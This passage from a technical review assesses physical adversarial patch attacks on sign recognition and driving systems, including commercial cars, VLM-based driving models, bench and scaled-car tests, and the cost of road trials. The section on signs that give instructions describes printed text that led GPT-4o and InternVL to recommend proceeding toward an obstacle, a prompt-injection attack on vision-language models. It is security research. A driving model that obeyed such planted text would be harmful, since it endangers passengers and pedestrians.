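But Car 2's stop sign function was easier to fool than the research models. RP2 transferred to the research models in 18.9% of cases, but it hid the sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The team suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms, or that an older model may still be in use because new designs take years to reach production, but they couldn't check either explanation. The average success rate of all six stop-sign patches on Car 2 was 33%, which understates the risk because anyone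 with access to the same model could find out which patches work on it. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer, so later software may behave differently.

The overall rate of 6.67% averages 33% for one function with zero for four others, so it is not the chance that a patch will work on a randomly chosen car. Testing one more car could change it considerably. The team also claims that its results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models, so the true share could be much smaller.

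The original rates describe a detector's errors on research models, while the new rate is calculated over whole drives past a sign. The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore does not measure how much harder production models are to fool.

Some of the patches may also have failed for reasons unrelated to transfer. In a separate outdoor test, the team printed an FTE patch optimised on YOLOv5 and tested it on the same model. Between 15 and 20 metres, it hid the stop sign in only 3.1% of frames. A patch that fails this often on the model it was optimised on is unlikely to hide a sign from any car throughout an approach.

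Map data can't explain the failures, because no map contains a sign just put up on a parking roof. For the same reason, the two successes may not carry over to public roads. If Car 2 uses a map, it might display a permanent stop sign there even when a patch hides the sign from its camera.

### Signs that stay in memory

The team found that some of the cars kept signs in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker, which keeps them for a few seconds. They parked each car, put a sign in view at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had stood and watched the car's display.

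Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was in view for only 1 second and the wait lasted 60 seconds. Car 1 never kept it in memory. Car 2 stopped displaying the stop sign only after passing the sign's former position, and the speed limit appeared on the displays as the cars passed that sign's former position. The team calls this spatial memorisation because the car drops a sign from memory after passing its position, not after a fixed time. The team tested waits of up to 60 seconds, so the memory may last longer.

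The design makes sense for a driver because the camera loses sight of a speed limit sign just before the limit begins to apply. The software therefore has to store the sign's position until the car gets there.

This kind of memory makes hiding attacks much harder, because if the camera recognises the sign for a second at any point of the approach, the car will display it, however well the patch works afterwards. It makes appearing attacks easier, because one brief false detection is enough.

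### Measuring success with memory

The team expressed this in two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the model first detects a clean sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) moments at which the car could memorise something. Researchers usually measure an attack in n distance bands, and each band contains m/n of these moments. If fᵢ is the share of frames in band i in which a hiding attack succeeds, and aᵢ the same share for an appearing attack, the success rates for a whole approach are

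SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) × (1 − a₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − aₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the chance that a hiding attack succeeds at every moment, and SysAA is the chance that an appearing attack succeeds at least once. Suppose an approach contains ten independent moments, with the same chance of success at each.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack, needs all ten | Appearing attack, needs one |
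|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

A patch that works nine times out of ten therefore hides the sign on only about a third of approaches. A phantom sign that works one time in ten appears on about two thirds of them. An average over distance can mislead even more. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half averages 50%, but its SysHA is zero and its SysAA is 100%.

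The formulas treat the moments as independent, but successive frames rarely are. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, a 90% success rate would stay at 90% for both kinds of attack. The true figure for a hiding attack probably lies between 35% and 90%, so SysHA likely underestimates how often the attack succeeds.

The formula for m also suggests that the rooftop tests were unusually hard for hiding attacks. If a car detects a clean sign from 30 metres and needs 1 second to memorise it, an approach at 5 mph contains about 13 moments, and one at 30 mph only about 2. With a 90% success rate at each moment, the patch would hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed, if the patch worked equally well at each moment.

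### Published attacks under the new measure

The team then printed the three hiding attacks again and filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres. They tested each on the model from its original paper and on six others. They knew only that t was at most 1 second, so they averaged SysHA over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Attack | Frames hidden, original model | SysHA, original model | Frames hidden, six other models | SysHA, six other models |
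|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the six other models, the average falls from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches. No commercial car was involved, so this drop comes entirely from the change in counting method. It brings the research models fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. The team concludes that spatial memorisation may be a major reason the attacks failed on the cars.

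This explanation fits the individual cars less well. Car 1 had no such memory but still recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, while Car 2 had it and was the only car that any patch fooled. Memory may explain why the attacks failed on Cars 3 and 4, but something else must have protected Car 1.

The new measure reverses the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing attacks. Counted by frames, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack on the original model. With memory included, the appearing attack reached 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other models, the rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Some refinements also seem to add little under the new measure. A design meant to make false signs work at more distances raised RP2's frame-level success by 22 percentage points, but its SysAA rose only from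 98.2% to 100%.

These figures suggest that phantom signs are a greater risk than hidden signs to cars with spatial memory, but they were calculated from research detectors. The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. If a production model rarely detects signs that aren't there, a phantom-sign attack could have a success rate near zero at every moment, and memory would then add little to it.

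A third type of attack makes a car misread a sign, for example by mistaking one speed limit for another. The patch would have to work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, or over the last few metres if later readings replace it. The team didn't test whether the cars keep or replace the first reading.

### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, for example by recommending that the car brake. These models differ greatly from sign detectors, so the results from the four cars may not apply to them.

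Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch of one square metre on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier, at 85 km/h. The researchers optimised each patch with about 6,000 queries, without using a surrogate. They name only Dolphins as the model queried, so it is not entirely clear whether each system had its own patch.

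| System | Unsafe recommendations without patch | With patch | Descriptions that mention the pedestrian, without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The first pair of columns covers both scenes and gives shares of frames, sampled every half second. In the pedestrian scene, LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in almost half of the frames, yet it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4% of all frames. At least some of its errors must therefore have occurred after it detected the pedestrian.

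Fernandez and colleagues also report that the errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average, and conclude that filtering over time would not help. The higher averages are hard to reconcile with the set-up, because a car at 85 km/h covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for only about seven frames. The study also has no control with a plain or random poster, so it can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any unusual roadside picture.

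The attack success rate counts recommendations, not collisions, so this is a component-level result. To justify using only a simulator, the paper states that weaknesses found in simulation "reliably transfer to physical systems", citing work from 2017 and 2020, which predates all three systems. The results from the four commercial cars give good reason to doubt that this is generally true. The paper does describe physical tests on a closed course as critical future work.

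### Transfer between vision-language models

A follow-up study by Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether patches transferred between the same three systems in the same two scenes. At the crossing, a patch optimised on one system produced the unsafe recommendation on another in 58% to 72% of frames. The paper reports that 73% to 91% of the effect carried over, calculated by dividing each rate by the patch's success rate on the system it was optimised on. For one pair, LeapVAD to OmniDrive, the published rates give 101% by this formula, not the 85% in the paper.

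These rates are far above the 6.67% on commercial cars, but the tests were much easier to pass. All three systems received the same simulated images, with no printing and no real camera. The researchers selected systems that use only cameras and have public code, and they measured success per frame rather than per approach. They suggest that similar image-processing networks explain the high transfer, and that OmniDrive's different network gives it partial protection. The evidence for that protection is thin, since on average 81% to 82% of a patch's effect carried over to each of the three systems.

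Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, tested conditions closer to those an attacker faces with a closed model. They optimised patches on three public versions of CLIP, a network that links images with text, and tried them on twelve other models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini. The patches were meant to make a model name a stop sign as the object most likely to affect the car's next decision, in 992 street photographs that contained no stop sign. The patches succeeded in 10.9% to 40.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.1% to 8.8% for two older patch methods.

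This is good evidence that surrogates can work against closed models and that the optimisation method matters a great deal, but it is only weak evidence about what happens on real roads. Guo and colleagues inserted the patches digitally into still photographs, and limited the change to each pixel to about 6% of the brightness range so that the patches would be inconspicuous. Printing and daylight could easily erase differences that small. The researchers also left out models trained specifically for driving, which they considered too narrow to be representative.

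### Signs that give instructions

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can also put up a sign with an instruction on it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wordings and colours that make a model follow such a sign. People can read the sign too, so it isn't an adversarial patch in the usual sense, but it tests the same premise. The attack depends only on the model's ability to read and its tendency to follow written instructions, not on the hidden features of a surrogate.

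The researchers first inserted the signs digitally into street photographs and asked the models the sequence of questions used by DriveLM, a driving system based on such a model. On photographs they had not used for the optimisation, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 81.9% of cases with a sign and 2.1% without one. The open model InternVL gave it in 51.3% of cases with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the attack added only 18 percentage points.

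For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs and placed them in front of a miniature car, with a second miniature car blocking its path. The correct answer was to stop, but the signs told the model to proceed. The table gives the share of photographs from the car's camera for which the model answered "proceed".

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
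| On the car blocking the path | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o followed the printed signs at least as often as the digital ones, so printing and uneven indoor light did little to weaken the attack. A camera can record large letters much more easily than the fine colour differences of a patch. In one example, the model described the obstacle and the danger of a collision but still recommended driving on because of the sign.

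Burbano and colleagues optimised the signs separately for each model, so the physical test doesn't measure transfer from one model to another. They removed the sign for the runs without an attack, but a sign with neutral text would have been a better control. They scored the model's answers to photographs, not collisions. The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, goes well beyond these results, since the only vehicle in the physical test was a small robot.

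The researchers also tested a conventional adversarial patch in a simulation where a drone had to choose a safe roof for landing. Although they had full access to the target model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. The researchers suggest that a small patch has little influence on a model that processes the whole scene and reasons step by step. The patches on bus shelters in CARLA, which were 5% to 7% as wide as the image at the decisive point, were far more effective against driving models. Because the two experiments differ in task, model and method of optimisation, it remains unclear from them whether small patches are a serious threat to this kind of system.

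## What hardware-in-the-loop and other intermediate tests add

Before a road test, researchers can replace simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. If a patch works in simulation but fails once they add a real camera or control unit, that part is a likely cause. This holds only if the real part receives the same input as it would on a road, which is hard to arrange for a camera.

### Two ways to feed a camera system on a bench

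Kühr, Hamad and colleagues describe the stages of a vehicle's camera system in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the image processing pipeline. This is not the 2022 review with the same short title. The sensor often reads out the image line by line, and its chip may remove noise or correct faulty pixels before a cable carries the data to the image signal processor. Software later in the pipeline can send commands back to the sensor, for example to change its exposure.

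In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test that injects image data behind the sensor, the bench takes the place of the camera:

1. The simulator renders the scene, including the patch, from the camera's position.
2. The bench converts the image to the format that the next stage expects and sends it there.
3. The control unit runs the driving software and outputs steering and braking commands.
4. The simulator moves the virtual car accordingly and renders the next image.

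Engineers can inject a finished colour picture directly into the detector, which skips the image signal processor as well as the lens and sensor. Or they can inject raw data into the image signal processor, which then processes it as usual. For raw data, the bench has to imitate the sensor's noise, number format and colour filters. Imitating the filters takes some work because many car cameras replace some of the usual red, green and blue filters with clear ones. The bench also has to respond to exposure commands as a real sensor would.

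To include the lens and sensor in the test, engineers can show the simulated scene on a monitor and film it with the car's camera. The rest of the loop stays the same, but the monitor changes the image in four ways.

- **Colour range:** A monitor mixes every colour from red, green and blue light, so it cannot show some strongly saturated colours. It can also match a printed colour to the human eye without matching it to the camera, whose filters respond differently.
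- **Brightness:** A white sheet that reflects 80% of the light has a brightness of about 7,600 candelas per square metre at 30,000 lux, the level in the rooftop tests of commercial cars. An ordinary monitor reaches perhaps 300. The camera compensates with a longer exposure or more amplification, which adds noise.
- **Refresh pattern:** A 60 Hz monitor redraws its image every 17 milliseconds. A sensor that reads line by line can therefore record the top of one image and the bottom of the next. The monitor's pixel grid can also interfere with the sensor's and produce false stripes, known as moiré.
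- **Focal distance:** Every object on the monitor is equally far from the camera, whether it represents a sign at 10 metres or one at 40.

If a lens is focused far away, a point at distance Z blurs over about f × A / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and A is the diameter of the lens opening. With f = 1,200, as before, and an assumed opening of 2 millimetres, a monitor half a metre away is blurred by about 5 pixels, a third of the image width of a 25-centimetre patch at 20 metres. An extra lens can make the monitor appear further away, but it adds distortions.

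The table shows which effects on a patch each method can reproduce.

| Effect on the patch | Injected finished picture | Injected raw data | Filmed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink colours, gloss, creases | Only as simulated | Only as simulated | Only as simulated, within the monitor's colours |
| Sunlight and shadow | Only as simulated | Only as simulated | Only as simulated, and much dimmer |
| Blur from the car's motion | Only as simulated | Only as simulated | Only as simulated |
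| Lens blur and flare | Only as simulated | Only as simulated | Real, but for one distance |
| Sensor noise and overexposure | Only as simulated | Only as simulated | Real, but at the monitor's brightness |
| Image signal processing | Only as simulated | Real | Real |
| Automatic exposure | Only as simulated | Real commands, simulated sensor | Real, but at the monitor's brightness |
| Errors of the detector | Real | Real | Real |

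No method in the table tests a printed patch. Filming a patch on a monitor reproduces what the camera would record more closely than injecting data does, but if the attack fails, the monitor may be the cause. In the robot-car experiment by Chahe and colleagues, for example, patches optimised without a model of the screen stopped working when the camera filmed them on it.

An attack's success can depend on a camera setting, which a bench that injects finished pictures cannot test. Kühr and colleagues placed a real stop sign 10 metres from a small camera and aimed a laser rangefinder at the lens from just below the sign. The detector missed the sign in the ordinary picture but found it with a confidence of 0.99 when the camera used its high dynamic range mode, which combines several exposures. This was a blinding attack rather than a patch, and it was tested on a single scene.

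### A printed patch on a static bench

Researchers can also test a printed patch in front of a real camera without using a car. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tested printed patches 2 inches wide, optimised to hide a green vase from the detector YOLOv2. They used a small embedded computer and a camera with fixed exposure, focus and white balance. The patch hung on a clear plastic sheet 5 inches from the camera, and the vase stood 1 to 20 inches behind the sheet. They tested each patch in 20 set-ups, combining five distances, two positions and two types of lamp, with 500 frames per set-up.

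The table adds up their published detection counts for each lamp. It leaves out one of the three optimised patches, whose totals include frames in which the detector counted the vase twice.

| In front of the vase | Vase detected, halogen lamp | Vase detected, LED lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 80% |
| Plain white square | 36% | 71% |
| Weakest optimised patch | 48% | 81% |
| Best optimised patch | 5% | 43% |

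With the best patch in place, the detector found the vase about nine times as often after the researchers replaced an indoor lamp with an LED. Changing the lamp had much less effect when there was no patch. The researchers had expected the patches to work better under the LED, not worse.

The white square also hid the vase more often than the weakest optimised patch did. At the longer distances, any square covered much of the vase in the camera's view. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore score a patch by how much it lowers the detection rate compared with no patch in the same set-up. This is better than counting missed frames, but the score still includes the effect of simply covering the object. Subtracting the white square's score of 0.24 from the best patch's 0.54 leaves about 0.30 for the optimised pattern.

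The 500 frames of each set-up show the same motionless scene, so the test is closer to 20 observations per patch than to 10,000. The test was open-loop with no vehicle, and the detector is now old.

### What a real control unit adds

In simulation, the driving software can wait until each image is ready. The simulator in the dirty road study was too slow for OpenPilot, so the researchers switched off OpenPilot's timer. On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the control unit runs at its own speed and the simulator has to keep up, so the bench can reveal delays that the simulation hid. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, which can matter near its minimum braking distance.

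A control unit that falls behind may also drop frames, which affects any tracker that counts frames. If the tracker adds a sign after four detections in a row, this takes 0.13 seconds at 30 frames a second, or 1.8 metres of road at 30 mph. If the unit processes only 10 frames a second, the same four detections take 0.4 seconds and 5.4 metres. A hiding attack then has fewer detections to prevent. But the tracker also takes longer to delete a sign it has already added, so dropped frames don't always help the attacker.

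Numerical precision can also differ. Researchers usually run detectors with 32-bit numbers, while many embedded computers work faster with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so engineers have to round the network's weights and intermediate results. The rounded network is in effect a slightly different model, and the patch has to transfer to it. If the detection threshold is 0.30 and a patch lowers a sign's confidence to 0.28, a small rounding error can raise the confidence back above the threshold, but rounding will probably make no difference if the patch lowers it to 0.05. None of the experiments described here tests the same patch on both versions of a network, so the size of this effect is unknown.

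### Attacks on a robot with its own computer

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026) tests attacks under the limits of an embedded computer. The researchers used two small vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but their measurements come only from the Yahboom. A neural network on the Yahboom turned each camera image into a target point on the track, and the robot steered towards it at 1 to 2 metres a second. To keep up with the camera, the network had to process each image within 33 milliseconds.

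Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack, and the researchers made 10 runs per attack. They measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average. The table shows some of the results.

| Disturbance | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | None | None |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.20 | 8% | 1% |
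| Digital pattern computed in one step (FGSM) | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
| Digital pattern computed in ten steps (PGD) | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Frames dropped on purpose | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | None | None |

The ten-step attack had the largest effect of these, but perhaps mainly because it slowed the robot down. The robot computed the pattern itself while driving, which made processing about 35 times slower and left it steering by outdated images. Most of the alteration may also have been noise, because with the stated settings the attack started from random noise and its ten steps could change each pixel by at most a tenth of the permitted amount. A printed patch would not slow the computer down, so this result is weak evidence about patches.

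Losing three quarters of the frames changed the steering much less than any of the image attacks did. This may not be true of a car. At the reduced frame rate, the robot moved about 20 centimetres between frames, whereas a car at 30 mph would move 1.8 metres.

The projector test is the most relevant to patches because a real camera captured the projected false lane lines, which then changed the commands of a moving robot. But the lines were ordinary lane markings in the wrong place, not an optimised pattern, and the researchers did not test whether their digital patterns would work in physical form. They also measured only steering values, not whether the robot left its lane.

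### Four kinds of test on the same small car

The most direct comparison of testing methods involves no attacks. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a DonkeyCar around indoor tracks and repeated the same drives in three partly or wholly simulated setups. This experiment is separate from the October 2026 survey with the same first author.

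The software-in-the-loop (SIL) version simulated both the car and its surroundings. In the vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) version, a real car moved around a room, but its software received only simulated sensor data, much as it would on a test bench that feeds it ready-made images. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the simulator rendered each image from the car's current position. In the mixed reality version, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

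The car failed a run if it hit an obstacle or left its lane. The researchers tested two driving systems: an end-to-end neural network that used the camera and had been trained on real images, and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, while the hard course had them in or just after a bend. A third course was in an unfamiliar room.

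| System and course | Real driving | SIL | VIL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
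| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures on every course. On the hard course, simulation produced false alarms for the camera network and missed the real failures of the depth-sensor system. In the unfamiliar room, simulation missed the real failures of the camera network. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these differences in driving the behaviour gap. They also measured it with the Fréchet distance between two paths, which is the length of the shortest rope that could keep two people connected while each walks one of the paths without turning back. For the camera network on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in SIL, 3.55 in VIL and 0.30 in mixed reality.

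To measure the actuation gap, the difference in how a car responds to commands, researchers sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. The simulated car turned left with a 45% smaller radius. The gap almost disappeared in vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) tests, as expected, because they used the same physical car. Some of the other measurements are hard to interpret. For example, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the real one with the same throttle, but at a much lower average speed.

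The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the simulated pictures with obstacles scored 0.21 and the mixed reality pictures scored 0.93. The researchers conclude that perception influenced behaviour more than actuation did. A further test of the depth-sensor system supports this, because the system had four failures on the real hard course when it relied on its sensor and none in eight runs when its planner was given the obstacles' true positions.

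The samples are so small that a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time even if the true failure rates were the same. The difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is much harder to attribute to chance. The simulator was not fully photorealistic, so a more realistic one might have produced a smaller gap. All the driving software ran on a workstation, so the experiment did not test the timing of an embedded computer.

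The camera network failed on every run of the hard course even though the vehicle had real motors and tyres, probably because the simulated pictures fed to it differed too much from its training images. Researchers testing a patch this way might blame the patch for such failures, so they also need runs without the patch to rule this out.

The success of mixed reality in this experiment is also weaker evidence for patch tests than it seems. The virtual objects were obstacles that the car only had to notice and avoid. In a patch test, the virtual object would be the patch itself, and the result would depend on its exact colours and details. Its ink and lighting would still be simulated, even in real surroundings. The similarity score was also high partly because most of each picture was real.

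Placing virtual objects accurately is also difficult. With two obstacles off to the sides, the overlap between the real and virtual outlines fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres. An error of that size could move a virtual patch partly off a real sign.

### Attacks in a simulated and a physical car

An older DonkeyCar experiment, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), did include attacks. It compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy. The paper calls driving the physical car "hardware-in-the-loop", although by the definitions used here it is a real drive at small scale.

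The researchers tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Their attack added a fixed digital pattern to the camera images to push the steering to one side. They varied the strength and direction of the pattern and whether it appeared throughout the lap or only near a bend. This gave 12 attacked laps per network in each environment. In the table, a failed lap is one in which the car left the track, even briefly.

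| Network | Failed laps, simulated car | Failed laps, physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The researchers also scored how serious each failure was. Of the 36 attacks, 20 had the same score in simulation and on the physical car, and the other 16 caused more serious failures in simulation. They suggest that real images are noisier and more varied, which makes it harder for a fixed pattern to control the network.

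In 285 tests of ordinary image problems such as blur, noise and artificial fog, 76 had worse results on the physical car and 44 had worse results in simulation, the opposite of the pattern for attacks. A simulator that exaggerates the effect of attacks can therefore still underestimate the effect of everyday disturbances.

The attack results often apply to patches only by analogy, because the pattern covered the whole image and the software added it after the camera had taken the picture. Printing, lighting, the lens and the sensor therefore had no effect on the pattern, whereas a printed patch would be degraded more before it reached the network.

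The experiment also does not show how well one attack transfers from simulation to reality. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, using simulated and real images respectively. The attack method learns its pattern from its target network's training images, so the patterns probably differed too. Chauffeur's zero failures on the physical car might be due to its training as much as to the noise in real images. Each setting was also tested for only one lap per environment.

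The paper nevertheless concludes that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. This is reasonable for cautious screening, since no attack in the sample did more damage on the physical car than in simulation. But simulation overstated the effect of 44% of the attacks, so it is not enough for estimating how often an attack would work.

The experiment gives another reason to measure how the whole vehicle behaves, not just what the networks output. In normal driving, the steering angles of the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable, but their positions in the lane differed for all three networks.

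### What a scaled car changes

A small car with real motors and a real camera still differs from a full-size car in ways that affect patches.

If speed shrinks by the same factor as length, 30 mph corresponds to 0.84 metres a second at 1:16 scale. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so with the same deceleration it shrinks by a factor of 256. A full-size car's 15 metres becomes 6 centimetres, which is equivalent to less than 1 metre at full scale. The DonkeyCar in the 2025 comparison braked less sharply and needed 18 centimetres on average, equivalent to about 3 metres at full scale.

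A small car can detect a stop sign very late and still stop in time, so a hiding attack that fails on it might succeed against a full-size car. Small-car tests are also unreliable for judging the danger of false stops, because an empty indoor track has no traffic behind the car to make sudden braking dangerous.

If a scale model shrinks the car, camera height, sign, patch and all distances by the same factor, the pinhole model gives the same picture. In practice, builders mount the camera where it fits. The height of a road patch in the image is proportional to the height of the camera, so a camera mounted twice as high as the scale requires makes the patch look twice as tall. Focus does not scale either, because the camera films objects one metre away instead of 16. Image resolution is often lower too. The cameras in *Mind the Gap* recorded 320 by 240 pixels, which leaves few pixels for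 a small patch.

Small research cars differ from full-size cars in suspension and weight distribution, and Lambertenghi and colleagues give both as reasons why their results may not carry over. Small research cars also usually lack the radar and emergency braking that might override the camera in a production car.

A scaled car may have a weak onboard computer or a powerful one, or it may leave the driving decisions to a computer elsewhere. In the 2025 comparison, a workstation made the driving decisions, while the Yahboom ran its network on board. Neither set-up shows how a car manufacturer's control unit would respond to a patch.

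Tests on a scaled car can therefore show whether an attack still works with a real camera and in a closed loop. But the distances and speeds at which the attack works cannot simply be multiplied by 16 to predict those for a full-size car.

### MetAdv and the missing sequence of tests

MetAdv, Liu and colleagues' platform, is meant to connect software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests in one system. Its top layer contains the attacks and controls the evaluation, its middle layer runs the CARLA simulator, and its bottom layer connects the simulation to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones. The physical attacks apply adversarial camouflage to objects, which the platform draws by combining CARLA's images with those from a second renderer that allows the pattern to be optimised.

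The paper describes this design but reports no test results, so its claim that the platform allows "seamless transitions" between simulation and physical vehicles remains untested.

Liu and colleagues also leave unclear what the physical cars would receive. They write that the bottom layer passes control commands from the simulation to real vehicles. If a car only carries out commands computed in the simulator, the test resembles the trace injection in the Toyota Camry and doesn't involve the car's own camera or detector. They do not explain how the platform would feed images into the closed camera system of a commercial car.

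For tests in a real vehicle, the researchers propose comparing how often human drivers take over. The takeover rate would reflect the attack's effect on the whole system, but it would also depend on how cautious the drivers are. To separate the attack's effect from the drivers' caution, the researchers would also need drives without an attack, preferably with the same drivers.

None of the studies described so far takes one patch through SIL, HIL and a road test. The dirty road study came close, but its simulator, miniature scene and real car did not test the same patch. A complete sequence would use the same pattern, model, scenario and measure of success throughout, and change one group of parts at a time:

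| Step | What becomes real | What a drop in success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation to injected raw data | Image signal processor and control unit | Processing, timing or precision weakens the patch |
| Injected data to filmed monitor | Lens and sensor | The optics, the sensor or the monitor weakens it |
| Monitor to printed patch | Ink and its reflection of light | Printing or lighting weakens it |
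| Static print to closed track | Motion and vehicle response | Changing views, the tracker or the controller weakens it |

At every step, the researchers would also need to test a clean object and one with a plain patch of the same size, and to record the detector's output and the car's behaviour separately.

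## Time, cost, safety and access limits on road tests

A complete sequence of tests ends with a printed patch in front of a real, moving car. The fourth premise in the argument from simulation to road is that someone can run this test often enough to tell the patch's effect from chance. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), most researchers do only limited real-world tests and describe the results qualitatively, largely because making and testing different patches repeatably takes so much work.

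### Counting the runs

The tests of four commercial cars covered 30 combinations of sign-recognition function, attack and surrogate. With three runs each, this came to 90 attacked runs, all at one speed and in similar sunshine. For one car, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports 42 runs, three past each of 14 signs (2 clean and 12 with patches). These took over 2 hours, or about 3 minutes each, because the driver had to circle back to the start every time and someone had to change the signs by hand.

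The team considered making 30 runs per sign, but estimated that this would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely. Its two time estimates are consistent with about 1.3 minutes per run and 5 minutes per sign change. The team could have limited the change in light by spreading the runs over several sunny afternoons, keeping to its test hours of 1 to 4 pm and checking the light with its meter. It would have had to test every sign each afternoon to avoid mistaking differences between days for differences between patches. With the extra sign changes, this would take about 14 hours, or five afternoons, per car.

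Other conditions are much harder to add, because each one multiplies the number of runs. With three speeds, three light levels, two kinds of weather and 30 repeats, the 30 combinations need

30 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 30 = 16,200 runs

If each run takes ten minutes, including a longer approach at normal speed and time to check the recordings, the tests would take 2,700 hours, or about 338 eight-hour days. At the team's pace of about 3 minutes per run, they would still take about 810 hours. Testing a clean sign and a sign with a plain patch on all five functions in the same conditions would add 5,400 runs.

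Researchers could test a sample instead of the whole grid, as the simulated study of adversarial textures did when it ran 100 of 5,400 possible configurations. Testing 100 of the 540 configurations in this grid 30 times each would take 3,000 runs, or 500 hours. The sample could show which conditions matter on average, but it might miss a patch that works only at one speed in one kind of light.

Repeating the same scene also adds less information than varying it. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* measured this for a pedestrian detector, using recordings of 100 people in a French fog hall. In medium fog, scores based on two people typically varied by about 30%, and scores based on 15 people by less than 10%. Keeping only about one image per second changed the score by about 1%. For a patch test, adding a second sign or a second print may similarly add more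 information than a thirtieth run past the first.

### Prices of tracks, benches and prints

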